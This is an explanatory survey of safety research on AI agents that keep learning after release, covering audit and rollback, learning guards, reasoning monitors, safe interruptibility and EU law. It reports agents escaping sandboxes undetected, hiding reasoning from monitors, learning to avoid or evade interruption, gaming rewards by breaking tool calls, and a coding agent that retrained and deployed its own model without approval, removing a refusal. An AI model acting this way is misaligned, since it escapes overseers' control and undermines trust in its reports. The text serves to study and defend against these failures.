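*Physics of RL* acknowledges its unrealistic assumptions, including that effects from different environments add together and that getting better at one way of doing a task does not improve the other way. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and checks it against real training runs. The aim is to find the pressures behind misaligned traits so that developers can deal with the cause.

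These results apply only partly to learning in use. They concern reinforcement learning on weights, so they are weak evidence about an agent that stores text, although such an agent can also learn what earns approval from a memory full of customer ratings. The o3 versions also lacked the safety training that a released model would have. If the toy model is right, an assistant that learns from one person's fairly uniform work should be under less pressure to become reward-seeking than a shared model that learns from thousands of customers, but no experiment has tested this. In a product, the user may also be the grader, and an agent that tries to satisfy the user is often doing its job. This becomes a problem when the user is satisfied but has misjudged the work, as with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

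### Testing the path as well as the starting point

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose to evaluate an agent's trajectory, meaning the path its behaviour takes as it learns. (The word usually refers to the record of one attempt at a task, but here it covers the agent's whole history.) They describe an agent at any moment by a behavioural profile, a list of its abilities and tendencies. Before release, the procedure would work roughly like this:

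1. Start many copies of the agent and give each a long series of simulated tasks, users and feedback, some of it hostile.
2. At intervals, switch learning off and measure the profile.
3. Use the results to map which profiles the agent can reach and how likely each is.
4. Train a separate monitor on the results to predict a profile from the agent's current state and the experiences it is about to have.

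After release, the monitor would forecast how each working agent will change and estimate the forecast's uncertainty. Running a full test on each agent after every update isn't practical. If a million people had personal agents, testing each agent once with 3,000 trials would take three billion trials.

Trajectory tests also need many samples, because the rule of three applies to whole histories. If 60 simulated histories all end well, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the share that end badly is about 5 percent. Lowering that limit to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 histories that all end well, each of which might represent months of use. The histories would also have to resemble what real users do.

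Pacchiardi and colleagues identify two fundamental obstacles to prediction. One is chaotic sensitivity, where tiny differences between two agents grow until forecasts fail, as weather forecasts do beyond a couple of weeks. The other is that an agent may be able to settle into any of several stable patterns, called attractors. For example, an agent that starts retrieving its refund conversations will create more of them and become harder to move out of that pattern, but a simulation in which no customer demanded a refund would not reveal this.

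A small experiment shows that models with similar training histories can end up behaving very differently. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) let the 2-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-2B choose its own rewards during 600 steps of training. All 60 runs began with the same model and used the same prompts in the same order. Some of the resulting models claimed to have feelings, one group spoke like party loyalists, and another gave themselves top marks for a finished draft. Zhong calls this a toy project. The models probably varied much more than ordinary assistants would, because they set their own rewards and nothing external kept the runs similar.

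Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest designing agents whose paths are easier to predict. One option is a contractive update rule, which brings two slightly different agents closer together when they have the same experience. MemRL's rule for valuing memories has this property. With a learning rate of 0.2, the gap between two agents' estimates shrinks by a fifth each time both get the same result, so a gap of 0.5 falls to about 0.05 after ten results. But a contractive rule for one part of an agent does not make the whole agent predictable. Agents with different estimates also retrieve different memories and act differently, so they may not get the same results.

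Pacchiardi and colleagues think their proposal is needed even with existing output filters, which will still be useful against clearly harmful responses but may miss new abilities and tendencies or catch them too late. It is not yet known whether agents are predictable enough for the proposal to work. The researchers want evaluators to find out, starting with today's agents that store memories.

### How learning could make agents safer

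Subramani and colleagues also describe ways learning could help. If an agent keeps its memory in plain text, a monitor can read what it knows and has concluded, as well as watch its reasoning and actions. A commenter on the essay suggested that what an agent chooses to remember may reveal its values better than its answers do. This seems plausible for an agent that does not consider who reads its notes, but an agent that seeks approval would have a reason to write notes that look good.

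Readable memory may be enough to make many learning agents manageable. The essay expresses hope that ordinary behavioural tests will still be adequate when updates are bounded and stored as text. The safety tests on memory agents give a reason for caution. Many of the entries that weakened refusals were ordinary notes about fixing software, and people can read such a note without seeing that it will have this effect.

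Another hope is that character training, which tries to give a model stable good values, will survive later learning. Samyani and Jozdien (*Beneficial Trait RL*, 2026) tried to replicate an OpenAI finding that reinforcement learning on realistic situations can instil traits such as truthfulness and acceptance of human correction. With GPT-OSS-20B, the training improved behaviour in new subject areas and made the model better at resisting prompts meant to give it a bad persona. Results on other models were much weaker, and they attribute this mainly to the quality of their data and to newer models having less room to improve. Resisting hostile prompts also doesn't show that a model will keep good values through thousands of weight updates.

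Subramani and colleagues suggest that companies could repeat character training while the agent is in use, for instance by doing a small amount before each daily update. This would restore some of the last-mover advantage, since the newest version would always have had recent safety training. However, it would also add another change to the policy that somebody has to test.

Continued learning could also let developers correct faults sooner. When an agent mishandles a new situation, they could retrain it, which might work better than adding another line to its standing instructions. But someone has to notice the fault, and the agent has to learn the right lesson from the correction. Subramani and colleagues say it is unclear whether a method that teaches skills well would teach good values equally well.

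An agent that remembers what it did can explain its actions better. Developers sometimes train models to admit misbehaviour, but a model may no longer have its earlier reasoning in the prompt when they ask about it. A detailed memory would give an honest agent the record it needs to answer, though a dishonest agent could use the same record to mislead them.

### Does open-ended work need weight updates?

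Much of the reassuring case depends on text memory being good enough that companies lose little by avoiding opaque weight updates. The essay calls it plausible that agents with readable memories could learn enough on the job to automate most white-collar work, and cites another post, *Prosaic Continual Learning*, which argues for this view.

Steven Byrnes, whom the essay quotes at length, uses "open-ended learning" to mean something much harder. He means what humanity has done since 30,000 BC, inventing new fields and building further fields on them without outside help. Byrnes believes that language models cannot do this. If that is wrong, he says, they would at least need to keep updating their weights, because they could not use centuries of interconnected new knowledge from the prompt alone. Models already struggle with a large body of interrelated facts when their original training contained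 nothing like it.

Experiments with current agents do not settle the argument, because their results conflict on how much memory alone can achieve, and their tasks are tiny compared with founding a science. As a compromise between the two positions, an agent could keep its discoveries in text, and its developer could periodically train a new model on them and test it before release. This would update the weights without letting them change unsupervised, but it might be too slow if each discovery depended on having absorbed the one before.

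What a pre-release test can predict will affect which agents companies build. Subramani and colleagues think it somewhat unlikely that companies will offer the public agents with unbounded, opaque updates, because of the risks. But they expect open-source versions once the technology is common, and if those were much more capable, commercial developers would be under pressure to follow. Companies might instead keep such agents for their own staff and a few trusted research partners, and regularly release tested, frozen snapshots to everyone else. Pre-release tests would then still apply to the public versions, but companies would be using the least predictable agents internally.

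## Tests of ways to detect, block and reverse harmful learning

When a learning agent does harm, the people responsible for it have to find the cause, prevent a repeat and undo the learning that led to the harm. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, divides oversight into auditing before release, monitoring during use and investigating incidents afterwards. Learning makes investigation much harder, because the agent may have changed many times since the incident.

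### Reproducing one action

To rerun a past action, an investigator needs a record of everything that influenced it:

- the version of the model's weights, and any adapter loaded on top
- a snapshot of the memory store, and a list of the items the agent retrieved from it
- the instruction files and the full text of the request
- the tools as they were at the time, with the results they returned
- the sampling settings, such as the temperature and the random seed

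The retrieved items need their own entry even though the snapshot already contains them, because a search of the same snapshot may return different items if the developer has since updated the search software. Tool results need saving because a web page or a customer's account may have changed.

Rerunning a request may not produce the same words, even from a complete record. Servers can group requests differently between runs, which slightly alters the arithmetic, and a small difference early in an answer can change the rest. It is therefore more useful to rerun the request many times and measure how often the agent makes the same mistake.

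*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends versioned records of each run, logs that reveal tampering, and a way to roll actions back. Protection against tampering matters more when an agent can edit its own files. The paper also recommends removing personal details from logs where necessary, which can make an action harder to reproduce. If a customer's exact words changed the agent's behaviour, an investigator can't work out how from a log that omits them.

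### Tracing a bad refund

Suppose the customer-service agent from the earlier safety tests offers a refund to someone who only asked when a parcel would arrive. The log shows three past conversations in its prompt. In A, a customer made an unreasonable demand for a refund, got it and gave five stars. In B, a customer received a justified refund for a broken lamp and also gave five stars. In C, the agent explained a delay and got three stars. An investigation might go like this, with invented numbers:

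1. The auditor restores the logged state and runs the request 100 times. The agent offers a refund in 70 runs.
2. Without A it offers 65 refunds, without B 66, and without C 72.
3. Without both A and B it offers 3.
4. With neutral text of the same length in place of A and B, it offers 4, so the length of the prompt is not the cause.

Either A or B is enough to trigger the refund, so an auditor who only removed one item at a time would have wrongly cleared both. With longer prompts, the auditor would have to remove items in groups, because ten items give 1,024 combinations to test, compared with eight for three items.

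The experiment also shows that deleting A, the only conversation in which the agent did anything wrong, would barely help. It might work better to add a note to B saying that the lamp was broken and that shop policy allowed the refund. Reading the entries would not have been enough to learn this.

### Tracing a weight update

An agent might instead have no memory store and train each night on that day's conversations. If the developer has kept every checkpoint, the auditor can run the parcel question on several of them to find the night when refunds became common. An agent that updates every five hours would have about 34 updates in a week. If the refund rate rose once and stayed high, the auditor could find the update responsible in at most six comparisons by halving the range each time.

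Finding the conversation responsible is harder, and there may not be a single one. Suppose 40 customers that day rewarded refunds, and each conversation raised the log-odds of a refund, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by 0.05. Together they raise the log-odds by 2, and the chance of an unwanted refund rises from 12 percent to about 50. If the auditor retrains without one of the conversations, the chance is still about 49 percent. Because training is partly random, measuring a difference that small would take many retraining runs.

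Comparing the two checkpoints internally might narrow the search. The auditor could look for features inside the model that had strengthened, since Soubki and colleagues found that features associated with high reward generally grew stronger. If a feature linked to placating customers had strengthened overnight, the auditor would know roughly what changed, but not which conversations caused the change or whether the feature caused the refunds.

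### Deleting a memory or restoring a checkpoint

Deleting a stored conversation is quick but may not remove its influence on the agent. By then, the agent may have noted in a summary that customers value quick refunds, built a tool for issuing them, and handled dozens of later conversations in the same way. Any of these can lead it to keep issuing quick refunds after the original conversation is deleted.

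To remove them all, the operator needs to know which entries came from which. *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces StepLearn, a memory system that keeps a list of the episodes behind each lesson. When StepLearn withdraws a lesson that has stopped working, it also records the lesson's identity so that the agent doesn't immediately learn it again. The refund agent would need something similar, because customers would keep giving five stars for refunds.

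Restoring a checkpoint removes all of the bad update's effects on the weights, including those nobody has noticed, but also everything useful the agent has learned since. If the weights are updated every five hours and the operator discovers the problem after three weeks, about 100 updates are lost. The operator could retrain from the old checkpoint without the bad conversations, but the later data would still be contaminated because they came from an agent that already gave refunds too readily.

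Another option is to train the unwanted behaviour out of the current weights and keep the rest. Shao and colleagues tried a short round of safety training on an Absolute-Zero model after its self-training. The share of safe responses rose from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its level before self-training. Such training may correct the behaviour without removing what the model learned, and a later update could bring the behaviour back.

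### Asking the agent to be careful

For agents that had changed in other ways, Shao and colleagues mostly tried adding instructions. They told agents with memories to treat the memories as references and decide independently. For the coding agent whose workflow combined three answers, they added a safety instruction to the combining step. The figures are percentages.

| Test | Before learning | After learning | With the instruction |
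|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: refusals of malicious code requests | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| Memory: unsafe responses to tempting histories | 0 | 71.8 | 51.4 |
| Workflow: refusals of malicious code requests | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |

In each case the instruction recovered only about a quarter of the lost safety, but adding it is still worthwhile because it is just a sentence or two long.

A safety instruction helped much more when agents took in tools from outside. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of eight popular GitHub projects, creating 371 samples, and asked agents to turn them into tools. The best of six models refused only 7.3 percent. When the prompt told the agent to assess a project's safety first and reject it if unsafe, that model refused 69.0 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate rose from 2.7 to 68.5 percent. Nearly a third of the malicious projects still got through. These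 refusal rates don't measure how many clean projects the instruction would block.

Shao and colleagues propose scanning the code of agent-written tools before storing it and having another model check it again whenever the agent reuses it in a new setting, but they did not test this.

### Using a lesson before trusting it

An agent that has just made a mistake can benefit from the lesson at once, although one mistake is poor evidence for a permanent rule. StepLearn therefore makes two copies of each lesson. The agent can use the first copy from its next step until the end of the episode, when the system deletes it. The second copy stays hidden from the agent until later episodes support it.

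Each lesson states when it applies, what to do and what should then happen. In later episodes, whenever the agent chooses a matching type of action in a matching setting, the system records the hidden lesson's prediction before the action runs and checks it afterwards. The episodes that produced the lesson don't count, and each later episode can contribute only one verdict. If *n* is the number of verdicts and *n*⁺ the number in favour, the agent may use the lesson permanently when

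*n*⁺ ≥ 2 and *n*⁺/*n* ≥ 0.67.

Two supporting episodes out of two are enough. Two out of three just miss, at 0.667, and three out of four pass.

Zhao and colleagues ran StepLearn through five rounds of 155 website tasks and 134 household tasks. With GPT-5-mini, it succeeded in 59.9 percent of website attempts and 84.0 percent of household attempts, compared with 55.6 and 71.3 percent for EvoTest, the next-best method. With a Qwen model, it led by 2.2 and 4.2 percentage points.

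The most useful result for oversight came from switching off the safeguards that withdraw or downgrade lessons that prove unhelpful. GPT-5-mini's average success rate on the household tasks fell from 84.0 to 76.4 percent. Most of the damage came late, with success dropping from 81.3 percent in the fourth round to 67.9 percent in the fifth. Lessons that have passed a test therefore need continued checking. The researchers also separately removed learning at every step and immediate use of lessons. They did not remove the waiting period, so these tests do not show how much it contributes.

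StepLearn was designed to improve task success, and its test for keeping a lesson permanently would not reject the refund lesson. Suppose the lesson predicts that a refund will earn five stars. If two later customers receive refunds for good reasons and give five stars, the lesson passes with a perfect record, even though the system never checks whether the shop wanted to give the money away. A safer version would also have to check predictions about cost and policy.

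On the website tasks, successful attempts can also bypass the waiting period. They go into a separate store without having to pass the test, and the agent can retrieve up to two of them as examples. An attempt that succeeded by a bad method could therefore influence the next task directly.

### Testing every update before it goes live

Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues (2026), in *Enmo Safety*, tested a stricter gate at Intel. Enmo is a layer of safety rules and instructions around a model whose weights stay fixed. It updates itself as follows:

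1. The system runs the model on practice prompts and collects harmful replies and needless refusals.
2. A second model reads up to eight of these failures and proposes one change to the rules or instructions.
3. A program rejects any change that breaks fixed limits, such as a new clause that tells the model to "always comply".
4. The old and new versions answer a separate set of test prompts. The new version survives only if harmful replies do not increase, needless refusals rise by no more than two percentage points, and at least one of the two falls.
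5. Otherwise the system restores the old version exactly.

The system saves every version and logs each decision with its reason and scores. The log helped when the gate wrongly rejected a change because one test result was missing. The researchers corrected the comparison and retested the change, and both decisions are in the log.

In the first run, the second model made eleven distinct proposals. The fixed limits stopped five and the test prompts stopped four, including two that would have increased harmful replies. The two that passed were instructions meant to reduce needless refusals. On new prompts, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with no harmful requests without the updated layer and 2.7 percent with it. The rate for GPT-5.3-Codex, which the system had not used during the updates, rose from 1.3 to 10.7 percent. The models apparently treated the new instructions as permission to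 comply. Neither overall change was statistically significant, but GPT-5.3-Codex got worse on every set of harmful requests.

The gate missed this partly because its test was small. It accepted the second instruction because harmful replies fell from one in 90 to none. By the rule of three, the true rate of harmful replies could still be as high as about 3.3 percent. A small test can also wrongly reject a change. The gate later rejected a redesign because Haiku gave three harmful replies instead of two, but on fresh prompts that redesign was the safest version for GPT-5.3-Codex.

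By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a 2 percent rate of harmful replies from a 1 percent rate takes about 2,300 prompts per version. If a loop produces a new version every five hours, testing the new versions alone would generate about 78,000 replies a week, and a person or a program has to judge them. The judging can also go wrong. Khan and colleagues found that most of GPT-5.3-Codex's apparent failures to resist planted instructions in their second round were summaries that only mentioned those instructions.

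They then required updates to pass on both models and fixed the judging. In a later test of six models, the revised layer significantly reduced unsafe replies in the two models that were least safe without it, from 12.9 to 7.1 percent and from 10.2 to 3.6 percent. The evidence for these reductions is moderate because the test involved 18 comparisons with no correction for their number. The four safer models showed no significant change.

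Surprisingly, the models were no safer on harmful requests that triggered Enmo's detection rules than on those the rules missed. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the standing instructions and from marking outside text as untrusted, but an auditor who looked only at the log of triggered rules would have credited the rules.

### Guards that learn

A guard is a separate model or program that checks what an agent is about to do and can block it. A fixed guard will not know every organisation's rules, so some researchers let the guard learn too. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) keeps the guard's weights fixed and gives it a memory of policies drawn from users' reports of its mistakes.

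LiSA assigns low confidence to general policies with little evidence behind them. If a policy has been right *s* times and wrong *c* times, LiSA models its reliability with the probability distribution Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *c*) and uses a low percentile of that distribution as its confidence. At the fifth percentile, for example, a policy that has been right once and never wrong has a confidence of 0.22, while one that has been right ten times and never wrong has 0.76. A threshold of 0.5 would admit only the second.

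The researchers simulated several days of use, reversed some of the users' reports at random, and tested the guard on cases it had not learned from. The table shows the guard's F1 score, averaged over three sets of privacy and agent-safety cases. An F1 of 1 means every decision to allow or refuse was right.

| Guard | All reports correct | 20% of reports reversed |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0.818 | 0.818 |
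| General policies only (ReasoningBank) | 0.936 | 0.857 |
| LiSA without the confidence test | 0.959 | 0.854 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.917 |

The confidence test prevents most of the damage from noisy reports and makes little difference when reports are correct. Random errors are easier to filter out than systematic ones, though, because they tend to contradict one another. If many users dislike refusals and report them as mistakes, their reports agree, and ten of them raise confidence as much as ten correct ones. LiSA partly addresses this by letting operators require more evidence for policies that allow actions than for policies that refuse them.

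Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCoEvo*, go further by training the guard's weights. Their system revises a set of written safety rules after each task and, less often, trains the guard on its accumulated decisions. The training penalises missed dangers more than false alarms and discourages the guard from moving far from its original version. The agent's own model stays fixed.

When the rules and guard were fixed, 28.4 percent of a stream of 1,024 tasks ended unsafely. Revising the rules lowered this to 18.0 percent, and training the guard after the first 512 tasks lowered it to 14.0 percent. The agent also completed 76.1 percent of tasks, up from 43.8 percent. But the system received the benchmark's official verdict after every task, which a company would rarely have.

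Of 300 new tasks, 200 involved attacks, and on these unsafe outcomes fell from 20 percent to zero. On the other 100, which tested more ordinary safety problems, unsafe outcomes rose from 17 to 23 percent and task success fell from 73 to 68 percent. The rise in unsafe outcomes, six tasks in 100, could be chance, and the rate returned to 17 percent after the guard had trained on the whole stream. Still, it suggests that a guard can improve on average while getting worse on some types of task.

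Training for too long also made the guard worse. In a separate validation test, the rate of unsafe outcomes fell from 18.5 percent to 6.6 percent by the thirteenth pass through the data and then rose, even though the training loss (the number that training is meant to reduce) stayed low. Cheng and colleagues could choose the best version because they had a test with known answers. A guard that learns therefore needs its own version history, fixed tests and rollback, like the agent it protects.

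### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so a monitor can check it for signs of risk. Das and colleagues compared the reasoning of learning and non-learning agents in SEABench, using 480 reasoning records from Kimi K2.5. They tracked each risk, such as an unsupported claim or a piece of private information, from where it first appeared to where the model resolved it or failed to. The non-learning agent resolved 72.2 percent of these risks, and the learning agent resolved 53.4 percent. The learning agent also overrode a safety limit in 39.2 percent of records, compared with 20.8 percent for the non-learning agent.

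They then built a monitor from these patterns. Two small classifiers pick out suspicious reasoning, and a language model checks whether the risk is still active. On 192 records that the monitor had not trained on, it caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe records.

The monitor looks less practical when harmful outputs are rare. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 outputs are harmful. At the same rates, the monitor would catch about 71 of them and raise about 960 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 15 would be real. That may be acceptable if an alarm triggers another automatic check, but not if each one interrupts a person.

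The monitor caught 90.0 percent of harmful outputs from agents that had changed their instructions, 88.9 percent from those that had changed their memory, and only 54.8 percent from those that had changed their tools. The totals imply that the 90.0 percent figure is based on ten cases. When the fault is inside a tool, the model can reason sensibly, call the tool and still leak private data. Detecting these leaks requires checking the tool's code and output.

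A monitor also needs access to the reasoning. Das and colleagues left Grok 4.3 out of this analysis because its developer encrypts the full reasoning and shows only an uninformative summary. For such models, only the developer can run this kind of monitor.

### When the reasoning is not there

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that monitors depend on were weakening. In the technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

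One of these properties is the need to write reasoning down. Without writing out its working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The previous best among the models tested was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at omitting specified content from their reasoning when told to, but they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

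These findings weaken the case for relying on a monitor like the one in SEABench. Deciding whether to include an insurance number in a message takes far less thought than a 40-minute mathematics problem, so a newer model could probably do it without writing anything a monitor could use. However, AISI measured what models can do when asked, not how often they hide their reasoning in ordinary use.

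Monitors that see only a model's actions can also miss harmful behavior. AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes (restricted computing environments) while such a monitor watched. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45 percent of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 percent overall. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

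Learning through weight updates could add to the problem by making an agent harder to monitor. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI found that better base models can do more without written reasoning, and that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what its reasoning shows (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026). They studied how developers build models, not updates during use. But if small updates after release have the same effect, a monitor tested at release could gradually miss more as the agent learns.

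An auditor can rerun a request with a memory removed, or on an earlier checkpoint, and compare what the agent does. This method does not depend on the agent's written reasoning, so good records become more valuable as that reasoning becomes less informative. It assumes that the agent behaves in the rerun as it did with the customer, but AISI found that models sometimes behave differently when they are being monitored.

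## Human control over updates

Good records and saved checkpoints let people undo an update. People also need to be able to stop a learning agent mid-task, and the interruption can become training data. If an agent receives less reward whenever someone interrupts it, ordinary learning will lead it to avoid situations where people interrupt it.

### The robot that stayed indoors

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so the trip earns 0. If the robot counts those trips, going outside is worth

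0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5,

and it learns to stay indoors. If it leaves them out, going outside is worth 1, and it keeps doing the more important job.

The robot compares two averages, one of which human intervention has lowered, and it doesn't need any wish to stay switched on to do this. The same comparison would favour jamming the off switch, because that would raise the value of going outside from 0.5 to 1. An office agent might face a similar choice between two ways of changing a customer's records, one of which goes through a reviewer who blocks half the changes.

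### Learning rules that ignore the stop

Orseau and Armstrong compare two classic learning rules. Both keep a table of values *Q*(*s*, *a*), each estimating the total future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step the agent receives a reward *r*, arrives in a new situation *s*′, and updates the table. In Q-learning the update is

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α)*Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ × the highest *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) over all actions *a*′].

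In Sarsa it is

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α)*Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′)], where *a*′ is the action the agent actually takes next.

As before, α is the learning rate and γ discounts later rewards. Q-learning estimates a situation's value from the best available action, even if the agent takes a different one, whereas Sarsa uses the action the agent takes.

The method depends on recording a stop as an action that the operator forces the robot to take, not as something that happens to it. Outdoors, the robot then has two actions: "carry", which earns 1, and "halt", which earns 0. Stepping outside earns nothing in itself. With γ set to 1 for simplicity, the rules give these results:

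| Rule | Value passed back when dry | Value passed back when raining | Estimate for going outside | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1 | 1 | 1 | Outside |
| Sarsa | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Inside |
| Safe-Sarsa | 1 | 1 | 1 | Outside |

Safe-Sarsa is Orseau and Armstrong's corrected version of the Sarsa learning algorithm. When the operator forces an action, the update uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead. The robot still halts, but the halt no longer affects its estimate of the value of going outside.

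This protection disappears if the log is wrong. If the system records the shutdown as the result of trying to carry a box, the learned value of "carry" becomes 0.5, and Q-learning also keeps the robot indoors.

The proofs assume a finite set of situations in which the agent tries every action infinitely often, so a stop button cannot work every time from the outset. The chance that pressing it takes effect can only rise towards certainty as the agent learns, which is awkward for an emergency switch. The guarantee also concerns the long run, and an agent can do a lot of damage before then.

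Another limit matters more for language models, which can plan around an expected stop. In one of Orseau and Armstrong's examples, a cautious routine gives a reward of 0.9 at every step. A better routine gives 1, but passes through a point where the operator can force a move worth 0. With a discount factor γ of 0.5, the better routine is worth 2 if nobody intervenes, and at most 1.75 if the operator intervenes at least half the time. The cautious routine is worth 1.8, so an agent that plans perfectly for these interruptions chooses it and avoids them. A language model whose prompt mentions the reviewer could reason the same way without any training.

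However, capable agents don't necessarily resist interruption. Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker guarantee for an ideal learner that eventually behaves well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. Nobody could build this learner, but it is a counterexample to the argument that a sufficiently intelligent agent must try to prevent its own shutdown.

Most of the weight-updating agents described earlier use neither Q-learning nor Sarsa. GRPO is a policy-gradient method, which adjusts action probabilities directly. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods could easily be made safe to interrupt. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, classifies both policy-gradient methods and Sarsa as unsafe to interrupt, though a simple modification can sometimes make them safe.

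The score-minus-average rule from the locked-door example shows the problem. Suppose the robot makes four attempts. It goes outside twice, earning 1 the first time and 0 the second, when it is interrupted because of rain. It sorts boxes indoors twice, earning 0.6 each time. The average is 0.55, so the outdoor attempts get +0.45 and −0.55, a total of −0.10, while the indoor ones get +0.05 each. Training therefore makes the robot more likely to stay indoors. Without the interrupted attempt, the average is about 0.73, the remaining outdoor attempt gets +0.27, and training makes the robot more likely to go outside.

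### What a deleted stop takes with it

Dropping interrupted attempts corrects the robot's calculation, but Orseau and Armstrong warn in a footnote that it can also introduce a bias. If an agent loses a point for failing and nothing for being interrupted, it does better by getting itself interrupted whenever it is about to fail. Cursor met a version of this problem when it discarded broken tool calls and Composer learned to break calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

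Removing stopped attempts from the training data can also make a dangerous habit look safe. Suppose an agent clears disk space with a shortcut that skips a check. Without supervision, 90 of every 100 uses would be harmless and 10 would delete a customer's files, but supervisors stop eight of those 10. The training data then contain 92 uses, 90 of them harmless, so the shortcut seems about 98 percent safe when the true figure is 90 percent. If supervisors had stopped all 10, it would have seemed 100 percent safe.

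The two examples differ because rain is not evidence about whether carrying boxes is a good idea, whereas a stop just before a deletion may be the most useful feedback the agent ever gets. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the operator has already designed a correct reward, so the agent has nothing to learn from being stopped. The reward for a general-purpose assistant that learns from star ratings or thumbs-up clicks is far from correct.

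It would be better to judge the agent's actions separately from the decision to stop it. The system could keep the attempt up to the interruption, mark the part that was forced, and have a person or a trusted program score what the agent was doing. The robot would then not be penalized for being stopped because of rain. The disk-clearing agent would get the same penalty whether the supervisor stopped the deletion or found it afterwards, so once someone had spotted the mistake, it would gain nothing by evading the supervisor. It would still gain from mistakes that nobody spotted. The method also relies on people recording why they intervened, which many won't do in an emergency.

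Agents that store their memories as text have the same problem. An agent might write a short, readable and accurate note that the supervisor blocks large transfers in the morning, and a later copy could use the note to evade the supervisor by scheduling large transfers for the afternoon.

Orseau and Armstrong also mention planned stops, such as operators switching an agent off at 2 a.m. every night. A nightly weight update would be another example. The agent should know about a planned stop so that it can leave its work in good order, but it should not resist. Orseau and Armstrong think this may need a completely different solution from the one for unplanned stops.

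### Who gets to change the agent

Someone also has to decide whether an update happens. A user can start one by correcting the agent, often without realizing that the correction triggers an update. The firm that deploys the agent can edit its instructions, connect new tools or retrain it on company data. The developer controls the update rule and usually the weights. The agent writes memories and tools, and with enough access it can make many other changes.

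*When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) gives an example of how responsibility can be spread across several parties. A developer takes effective steps to stop its model from discriminating by race. A software company then retrains the model for the insurance industry, and a salesperson who uses the tool for months unintentionally teaches it to discriminate against clients. The salesperson probably couldn't have detected the change, and the developer, who could have tested for it, no longer controlled the model.

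Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, argues that AI companies are convenient targets for regulation today because they have both the expertise and the control. When models keep learning in use, some of that control moves to people who know far less about them. He accepts that a user who deliberately trains a model to break the law should bear some responsibility. The developer's responsibility for building a tool that users could alter in this way is harder to determine, particularly if those users are hard to find or cannot pay damages.

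### An agent that retrained its own model

In September 2026, the AI security company Irregular showed what can happen when nobody has decided what the agent itself has the authority to do. Its *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes a system in which the same openly available model powered both an application that translated plain requests into a query language and the coding agent that maintained the application.

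The query language was invented, and the application initially got none of the test queries right. Irregular told the coding agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to fix them. The instructions didn't mention training or replacing the model. The agent decided that the shared model was the cause, retrained it, and deployed the new version. That changed the application and every later copy of the agent.

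The environment strongly affected how often agents proposed retraining. They proposed it more often when they had training tools and the model's weights, and less often when they could clearly fix the problem in the application's code. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the files suggested it, but they completed the whole update less reliably. Retraining was sensible in this setup because no model could have known an invented language in advance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that agents may treat their own weights as another part of the system to repair, but not evidence that they want to change themselves.

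Retraining also had effects beyond the repair. Irregular showed that a retrained model could absorb sensitive information and later reproduce it without access to the source, and that agent-led retraining could remove a refusal the model had learned. Either change would reach everyone who used the shared model.

Training a model and deploying software are both normal engineering work, and the agent had the technical means to do both, but nobody had decided that this job included replacing the model. Irregular recommends controls on whether a task may include changing the model, and on how someone evaluates and approves the result. A simple version would let an agent prepare a new checkpoint but require a separate account, which the agent cannot use, to deploy it. An instruction to ask first gives weaker protection, especially if the agent can edit the file that contains it.

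### Substantial modification in EU law

The European Union's AI Act has specific rules for high-risk systems that learn after release. The high-risk category covers some regulated products and certain uses in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. Before releasing a high-risk system, its provider (usually the developer) must carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements.

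A substantial modification makes it a new system in law, which needs a new assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains the definition. The change must come after release, and the original assessment must not have foreseen or planned it. It must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter its intended purpose. (CERRE is a Brussels think tank. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that gave support or input to the series, though CERRE says its authors work independently.)

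The European Commission's *Article 43* page gives the main exception, which covers systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to these systems do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". According to CERRE, the changes must also stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

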